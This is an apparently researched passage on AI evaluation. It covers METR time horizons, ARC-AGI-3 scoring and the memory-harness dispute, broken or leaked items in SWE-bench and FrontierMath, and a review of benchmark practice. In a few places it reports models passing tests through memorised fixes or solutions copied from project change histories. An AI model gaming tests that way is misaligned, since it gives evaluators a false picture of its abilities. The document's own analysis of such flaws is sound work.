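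Witkin bases his main criticism on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Every METR task must be automatically scorable, and none involves dealing with other autonomous agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, a single mistake is rarely heavily penalized, and the environment rarely changes unless the system changes it. By contrast, when a programmer repairs the payment page of a busy online shop, customers keep arriving, colleagues are editing the same code, and one bad command can take the shop offline.

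The lack of punishment for mistakes can make a large difference. On the December 2025 curve, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete about half of connected five-hour tasks, partly because it can notice an error and try again. If a job instead consisted of five independent one-hour steps, each with a 71% chance of success, and failure at any step were final, the model would complete the whole job only about 18% of the time.

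Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result. The figure is a useful corrective to the headline chart, though it covers models released by early 2025. Messy tasks may also take humans longer on average, which would account for some of the low success rate. Isolating the effect of messiness would require comparing messy and tidy tasks that take humans the same amount of time.

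Witkin also raises the problem of contamination. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original benchmark and found eleven with public solutions and ten more in which only the tasks were public. He concludes that nearly two-thirds pose some risk. These are counts of families, which vary in size, so the share of individual tasks could be higher or lower. A public task also gives models a much smaller advantage when its solution isn't public. Still, any advantage would raise some scores and not others, and the fitted curve doesn't show whether a model succeeded through recall or skill.

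A more direct check is to see how models do on work that people actually give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written when the November update appeared, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. He finds that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

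The benchmark side of that comparison is Naam's estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many tests, not a METR measurement. Naam uses a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index overstated a model's ability on METR's tasks by five points, the gap would halve. The two sides may also measure human time differently. Naam notes that people expected an expert in the particular field to be as much as ten times faster than METR's engineers. If this accounts for a factor of ten, models would still fall short by a factor of three or four at the two companies, which is much less than the headline figures.

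The growth rate is the more serious part of Naam's argument. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a given ability by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and METR's trend would be no better a guide to ordinary work than its horizons. Five months at one company is a short record, however, and people may give a system harder tasks as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement. Testing each new model on the same sample of past internal tasks, with the results judged by the people who originally needed the work, would prevent changes in task difficulty from hiding improvement.

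## ARC-AGI-3 and tests made of unfamiliar tasks

METR's software tasks resemble the problems that developers train their models on, so a high score may partly reflect practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games designed to remove that advantage. Players have never seen the rules and must work them out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI tests, released the set in March 2026. AI systems score higher when they need fewer moves to learn and win each game.

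The ARC Prize Foundation's tests build on a 2019 proposal by its co-founder, the AI researcher François Chollet. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he proposed measuring general intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system learns to do something new. Suppose two players each win a new card game nine times in ten, but one needed 10 practice games to reach that level and the other needed 100,000. An ordinary exam would give them the same mark because they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the first is more intelligent.

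A comparison between people and AI systems is fair only if both start with similar knowledge. The games in ARC-AGI-3 therefore rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and collide, or that some things pursue goals. They leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

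### Playing one environment

The foundation calls each game an environment. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. An AI system receives each grid as text, with a short prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win.

In an environment called s5i5, for example, a newcomer might click on shapes and notice that one click lengthens a coloured bar while another rotates part of the machine. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces notes that OpenAI's model kept while playing this game. According to one note, clicking the cell at (39, 4) shortens the part with colour 9, and clicking (59, 11) lengthens the part with colour 14. Another note contains a plan to extend colour 8 to length 3, retract colour 10 to length 2, and then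 shorten colour 8 to length 1.

The player also has to work out what counts as winning. The first level is deliberately easy, so that finishing it gives the player a clue. In one environment, a player who moves at random wins the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels combine several rules, and the designers aimed for random play to win no more than once in 10,000 tries.

### Scoring by number of moves

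The foundation paid members of the public to play in San Francisco to find out how many moves people need. Ten people tried each environment, and the environment qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished it. If that number is h and the AI system takes a moves, its score for the level is (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more, as in this invented run:

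| Level | Weight | Human baseline (moves) | AI system (moves) | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is 5.53/15, or about 37%, even though the system finished four of the five levels. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works. It also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves, so the slowest possible success scores 4%. A low score can therefore mean that a system learns slowly or doesn't learn at all, and only the replays show which.

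A score of 100% is demanding because the baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public environments.

The score counts only moves, so a system can compute for any length of time between them without losing points. This matters if "efficient" is meant to cover more than the number of moves. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $342 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed.

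### Hidden environments and ARC Prize's rules

The foundation published 25 environments and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden ones, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and reserves the other 55 for a prize competition. Its official leaderboard excludes results from the public set. To demonstrate why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying human moves.

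ARC Prize's published policy for verified scores requires developers to agree not to retain any test data. The foundation runs the tests itself, without web search. AI companies are among its donors, but the policy gives donors no say over methods or publication, and staff with a personal interest in a company must withdraw from decisions about it. Developers of verified systems may display an "ARC Prize Verified" badge, which confirms that a third-party evaluator obtained the score. No minimum score is required to earn the badge.

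Each verified score comes from a single run, so readers cannot tell how much it would vary if the foundation repeated the test. The foundation's policy limits each run to $10,000, but every published run of GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000. The exception was probably sensible, because enforcing the limit might have lowered the scores, but readers don't know what budget will apply to the next model.

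The foundation compares public and semi-private scores for signs that hidden environments have leaked. To interpret the difference, it must know which set is harder, but its documents are inconsistent. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public set as easier, while the policy, as of November 2026, describes it as harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% in the official test, which fits the paper's description better. If the foundation is wrong about which set is harder, it could mistake a leak for a normal result.

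### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

| Date (2026) | System | Verified score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard (early version) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

At release, the best models could hardly play. A system would score 0.50% by completing only the easy first level, at human speed, in about four of the 55 environments. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores as first published, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. Those scores used the second-best of the ten human players as the baseline. The April revision switched to the easier median baseline and put Opus 4.6 first, but the ranking meant little because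 every model still scored below 1%.

Scores rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and around the same time the foundation changed the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to a repost of its announcement, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The March scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those from July and September, although the new prompt probably explains little of the rise from under 1% to 30%.

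ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation tested Opus 5 only at its High reasoning setting because time was limited. Opus 5 might have scored above 30.16% at its strongest setting.

### The memory each harness supplied

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ mainly because of what the model could remember. The dispute over this had started in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

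OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

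The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its approach as a fair comparison without company-specific settings. The two sides also disagreed about whether the official test had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the test would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage even though the harness was nominally the same for every company.

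In September the foundation tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done with Sol. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did better with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

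### Which claim each score supports

In May 2026, OpenAI published guidance for third-party evaluators that helps interpret these numbers. Its main advice is to decide what claim a test should support and then choose a harness that suits that claim.

To support a claim about the best a system can do, evaluators should give it the tools, memory and budget that a capable user would reasonably provide, and explain why that set-up is realistic. Astra's 99.9% is evidence of its best performance in this sense. The memory settings are a realistic choice because OpenAI already uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

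To show that one system is better than another, evaluators need to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. Astra's Standard scores allow this kind of comparison. The best comparison for Opus 5's 30.2% is Astra's 54.8%, because both come from settings called "high", though the two companies may mean different things by the word. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is therefore probably nearer 25 points than 70.

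A claim that safeguards will hold requires evaluators to mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could manage.

OpenAI advises evaluators who compare systems under different optimised set-ups to label the comparison accordingly, but it did not follow this advice very closely when it launched Astra. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra ran with two settings changed. Many news outlets repeated the comparison with Sol, including TNW, which later corrected itself. In the Standard harness, Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol.

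Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that an early draft of the announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and that two Stanford researchers suspected OpenAI of repeating tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. ARC Prize's own results include both 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at high, so OpenAI may have switched to the better of two verified results. Picking the best of six runs inflates a score a little, but even the worst of the six was 96.7%.

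A harness can also contain a lot of human help. Before the release, researchers at Duke University used a few public environments to build a harness around Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one environment, mostly because its strategies suited that game. In another environment, the model scored 0% with or without it. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. ARC Prize has not listed this as a verified score in the results above, and the score would mean little if it came from the public environments, where replaying human moves earns 100%.

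### The effect of a larger budget

Budget can matter as much as memory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models a budget of 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, to work on simulated cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's guidance, raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. The institute's results are therefore lower bounds on what the models could do.

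OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. If one attempt at a task costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. That may be too expensive for a company's routine work, but it is cheap for a criminal who needs to break into a bank only once.

A run on ARC-AGI-3 can cost less when the model reasons more. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while its run with reasoning turned off cost $49,791 and scored much lower. ARC Prize does not explain the difference, but a model that plans badly probably needs many more moves, and each move costs money. A spending limit can therefore restrict a model that plans badly more than one that plans well.

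### Practice on similar games

ARC-AGI-3's two predecessors also consist of puzzles that models are not supposed to have seen. The player must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Models made little progress on the first test from 2019 until 2024. By September 2026, Astra was scoring 98.5% on it and 95% on the second.

The foundation believes some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised on so many kinds of puzzle that few of the hidden ones are really new to it. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours while solving these puzzles, although nobody had named the test or told it which number stood for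 which colour. The model had therefore probably seen a lot of ARC material, but this doesn't show that Google trained it for the test on purpose.

Developers could do the same with games. The foundation tried to make this harder by giving the hidden environments different rules from the public ones and publishing far fewer examples than before. There is some evidence that this worked, as ARC Prize reports that a prize-winning competitor found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard. But a developer who builds thousands of original games may still cover many of the ideas in the hidden set, and the foundation cannot inspect training data to find out. OpenAI states that Astra's two harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this does not tell us what games the model played in training.

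By Gulliksen's rule about coaching, training on games would not make the score misleading if it also made a model better at learning other unfamiliar things. OpenAI's own results are mixed. Between Sol and Astra, the score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%, but the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score that combines many tests, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. Since the two models differ in many ways, neither result isolates the effect of training on games.

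A better check is to give existing models a new kind of test on the day it comes out, before developers can train for it. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle carries over only partly to another. Some of that gap may come from the harness, since the older puzzles don't require a model to remember dozens of moves.

### Solving the test and general intelligence

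ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation calls this a major milestone but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that solving them would not prove general intelligence.

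OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, telling reporters at Astra's launch that people might look back and date the arrival of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Chollet's statements give this view some support. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he said in the spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. OpenAI also has a good argument that the 99.9% score is the fairer measure of what Astra can learn, because a test that erases a player's thoughts after each move partly measures how well the player takes notes.

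Even a perfect measurement of learning in small games would not settle whether a system has reached AGI. EconoTimes (2026), a business news site, notes that OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test. A program can check for success in the games, as it can in METR's software tasks, but often cannot in ordinary work.

People and models may also solve the games in different ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) describes a collection of recordings of people thinking aloud as they learn ARC-AGI-3 games. Researchers can compare these with models' records of their own play. If people form and discard theories about the rules while a model recognises patterns from thousands of practice games, a person and a model with equal scores would be expected to perform differently on a game unlike any of the practice games.

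With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models. By early December, the blogger thezvi was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, but a newer model can improve on a score of 99.9% by only a tenth of a percentage point. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Neither has an obvious equivalent of counting moves, so the judges may have the same difficulty METR's researchers had in deciding whether a model's ideas were good.

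## Faults and leaks in SWE-bench and FrontierMath

The arguments over ARC-AGI-3 were about what its scores meant, and nobody disputed that the software had counted the moves correctly. In other tests, the marking itself has been wrong. SWE-bench, a family of programming tests, and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, both use software to mark answers. In 2026, OpenAI re-examined two versions of SWE-bench, and Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, re-examined the FrontierMath problems. Between them they found faults in several hundred items.

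### How a software issue becomes a test item

Someone who finds a fault in open-source software can describe it in a public report called an issue. A programmer then submits a fix, usually with new tests to show that the fault has gone. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned issues and fixes from 12 Python projects into test items. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. Software then runs the tests that the human fix made pass, and older tests that check whether anything else has broken. The model gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

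Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. In one item, the task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints, the notes in code that specify what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed it added a function called get_annotation, and the tests require a function of that name. The issue never mentions the name, so a model that solves the problem with a function called something else fails. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. It calls tests wide if they check for things the model was never asked to do. For example, one programmer fixed three faults at once in a mathematics library, and the tests check all three fixes even though the item describes only one of the faults.

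OpenAI had already tried to remove such items. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 original problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems, and the company used them in its safety framework to track how well models can act on their own.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

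By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to faulty test items. It chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. Another team checked every fault they reported.

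They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other faults. OpenAI judged the 82 problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, even for the most capable person or model.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could solve them honestly and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that.

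This also helps to explain why the faults mattered little at first. If a model fails 350 of the 500 problems, faulty problems can account for at most 82 of those failures, or 23%. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 96, so faulty problems could account for most of its failures.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced edit_only.

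To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it, while a second system checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some items from memory. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task's issue and fix, including line numbers, when prompted with only the task's identification number.

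These examples are striking, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out. The 31 solved tasks are better evidence that leaks raised scores, because a model probably could not have guessed all the hidden requirements.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder noted that a contaminated test can make rival models look better, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to retire this one. But OpenAI had helped to create the test, and anyone can check the examples OpenAI gave against the public code.

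### SWE-bench Pro and the 70% ceiling

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems, some of which would take a professional days, drawn from 41 projects. Outsiders can see only the 731 problems in the public set. The rest come from projects that Scale holds back or from the private code of start-up companies. When the test launched, the best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3%.

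Scale tried to address both weaknesses of the older test. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts added a list of requirements to each problem and checked that the tests were relevant. For its public set, Scale chose projects under licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code. Scale reasoned that AI companies would probably leave such code out of their training data. But a licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading public code, so this protects the test much less than keeping the problems secret would.

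Others followed OpenAI's lead. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, put the test on its public dashboard and promised "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities" in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers looked at each task, and they found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered tasks that the filter had let through, so there may be more broken tasks.

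If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct answer, a perfect programmer who never cheated would solve the other 512 and score 70%. But OpenAI reports that scores on this set rose to 80.3% within eight months, or about 587 tasks. At least 75 of those passes would then have come from broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one.

This is partly because tasks can be broken in other ways. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes, which raises scores. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%. The table gives the highest honest score under each review.

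| | AI-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Highest honest score if every broken task rejects correct answers | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks with tests that mainly check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Highest honest score if the model passes all of those | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Share of the other broken tasks it must also pass to reach 80.3% | 15% | 20% |

Weak tests therefore close some of the gap but leave about four or five points. A correct answer can still pass a strict test if the model happens to choose the function name that the test requires, or infers it from the style of the surrounding code. To close the rest of the gap, a perfect programmer would need to pass only 15–20% of the remaining broken tasks this way. A model that solved 90% of the sound tasks would need to pass nearly half of them, which is a lot to attribute to luck.

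Memorised or copied answers could account for the difference. In February OpenAI had found fewer leaks in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix, but the models with the later scores may have been trained on more leaked material. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. METR found similar shortcuts in its time-horizon tests.

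OpenAI may also have overestimated the number of broken tasks. Its engineers judged whether a task was fair after reading the tests and the official solution, without having to solve it themselves. A requirement that looked impossible to infer might be fairly obvious to someone who had spent a day with the code. If so, models could pass many of the tasks honestly. An honest solver could reach 80.3% only if no more than 19.7% of the tasks, or 144, rejected all correct answers.

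A score for each type of broken task would help to separate these explanations. If the surprising passes were mostly on tasks with weak tests, there would be little reason to suspect memorisation. If they were on tasks with strict tests, someone could check how often the submitted code contained a hidden name that nothing in the project suggests. Deleting the change history and running the models again would show how much they had copied from it. OpenAI could check for an overestimate by giving the supposedly broken tasks to engineers who have not seen the solutions and counting how many they solve.

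Broken tasks can narrow the gap between models, and leaked answers to those tasks can reverse their ranking. Suppose 30% of tasks are broken, and model A solves 90% of the sound tasks while model B solves 80%. If both fail all the broken tasks, they score 63% and 56%, so model A leads by 7 points instead of 10. If model B has memorised the answers to 30% of the broken tasks, it scores 65% and overtakes model A.

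### FrontierMath's unpublished problems

FrontierMath had better protection against leaks from the start. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the test, so there were no old solutions to find, and Epoch AI published only a few of the problems. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer, often a whole number, which software checks against the official one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The current version has 338 problems, twelve of them public. Tiers 1–3, which begin at undergraduate level, contain 295 problems, and Tier 4 contains 43 at research level.

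Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the first 300 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI could see every problem and every solution except the solutions to a held-out set of 50. Epoch could use the problems to test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing OpenAI's support, because its contract required permission to do so. On 20 December, OpenAI presented o3 with a score of just over 25%, when other models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, but didn't say who owned the problems or could see the answers. In January, one of Epoch's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor said that the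 mathematicians had followed strict rules to keep their problems confidential, and that many did not know about OpenAI's involvement.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that there was a held-out set OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing that set. The mathematician believed that OpenAI's self-reported score of 25% on Epoch's test was genuine, but said Epoch had not yet verified it.

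Even if a developer keeps a promise not to train on the problems, they can still affect its score, as several people pointed out in reply to the post. A developer that can run the test whenever it likes can use the results to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it compares twenty versions that would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run. With 300 problems, chance typically moves a score by 2.5 percentage points. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best of the twenty will score about 30% without being any better than the rest. Epoch's account contains no evidence that OpenAI did this, and Besiroglu noted that OpenAI's employees had described the set as "strongly held out".

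The 50 held-out problems would not reveal such a small inflation, because chance typically moves a score of 25% by about 6 points on a set that size. They would expose a more serious worry, a model that had memorised most of the other answers, because its score would drop sharply on the held-out problems.

### Errors in 147 problems

FrontierMath contained many mistakes, and its secrecy may have made them harder to find, since few outsiders could read the problems. According to a notice posted in May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, the figure rose to 42%, or 147 of the original 350 problems. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12.

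Specialists had vetted these problems before release, and engineers had vetted both versions of SWE-bench. Such checks evidently miss many errors. A mathematician reviewing a difficult solution may overlook the same mistake its author did, but has a reason to look again when several strong models agree on a different answer.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, 19 of which had errors. If correct answers to all 19 were marked wrong, an honest solver could have scored at most 62%. Correcting the errors should therefore raise scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a digital agency, reports that GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% to about 72.5%, while the ranking of models hardly changed.

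The increase is suspiciously large. At 35%, GPT-5.5 would have solved 17 or 18 of the original 50 problems. If it had solved none of the seven that Epoch removed and now solved all twelve that Epoch corrected, its score would be about 30 of 43, or 70%. The corrections could explain nearly all of the increase, but only if almost every error had kept GPT-5.5 from being marked correct. Other changes to the test or ordinary variation between runs may also have contributed.

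The old errors in the answer key could still help detect leaks. A model that solves a problem correctly should disagree with a faulty key. If it gives the same wrong answers as the key on several problems, it has probably seen the key, unless the mistakes are natural ones to make. Epoch could check its records of earlier runs for such matches.

Soon after the correction, in September, the Chinese technology news site 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Astra had scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, compared with a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025.

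OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems. Comparing Astra's scores on the problems OpenAI can and cannot see would show whether this access helped. It is unlikely to be the main reason for Astra's score, because Anthropic has no such access and, according to Digital Applied, its Claude Fable 5 had already scored 88% in June.

Epoch's next test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, uses 68 of the unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a proof-checking program, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none.

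This design has no answer key that could be wrong or leak. Someone still has to translate each question into Lean, and a bad translation could turn a hard question into an easy one. Solutions will also reach training data as people publish them. When it tests later models, Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before the model's training ended and compare all models on the rest, so the test will shrink as mathematicians and AI systems solve more problems.

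### A review of 445 benchmarks

SWE-bench and FrontierMath are unusually prominent, and most AI benchmarks never get this much scrutiny. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers design benchmarks in general. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

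For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring, and the claims based on the results. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and a model scores only if its answer exactly matches the official one.

Some of the questions required judgement. A second reviewer independently repeated the work for 46 papers, and the average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore approximate, though most of the differences are too large for this to matter.

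| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it wants to measure | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| The paper compares models with people | 32.4% |
| At least some tasks are a random sample | 17.1% |
| The results include uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The tasks are complete pieces of real work | Under 10% |

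Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of abilities whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, researchers took all of the tasks from sources that happened to be available, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

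The lack of statistics is probably the easiest weakness to fix. On the private part of Tier 4, each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a five-point lead amounts to two more problems solved. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3 points, even without accounting for the broken tasks.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define the ability being tested, make sure the test measures nothing else, choose representative tasks, and state the limitations of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the errors that models make, and explain why the test measures what they claim. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by studying errors, 18 months after releasing the benchmark.

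A review of papers cannot show whether any particular score is right. The reviewers recorded what researchers wrote about their benchmarks and did not rework the answers. A paper could define its terms, sample at random and report margins of error, and still have an answer key that was 42% wrong. Conversely, tasks chosen for convenience may turn out to be representative, and researchers may have made checks they didn't write up. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which are often the ones that appear in product announcements.

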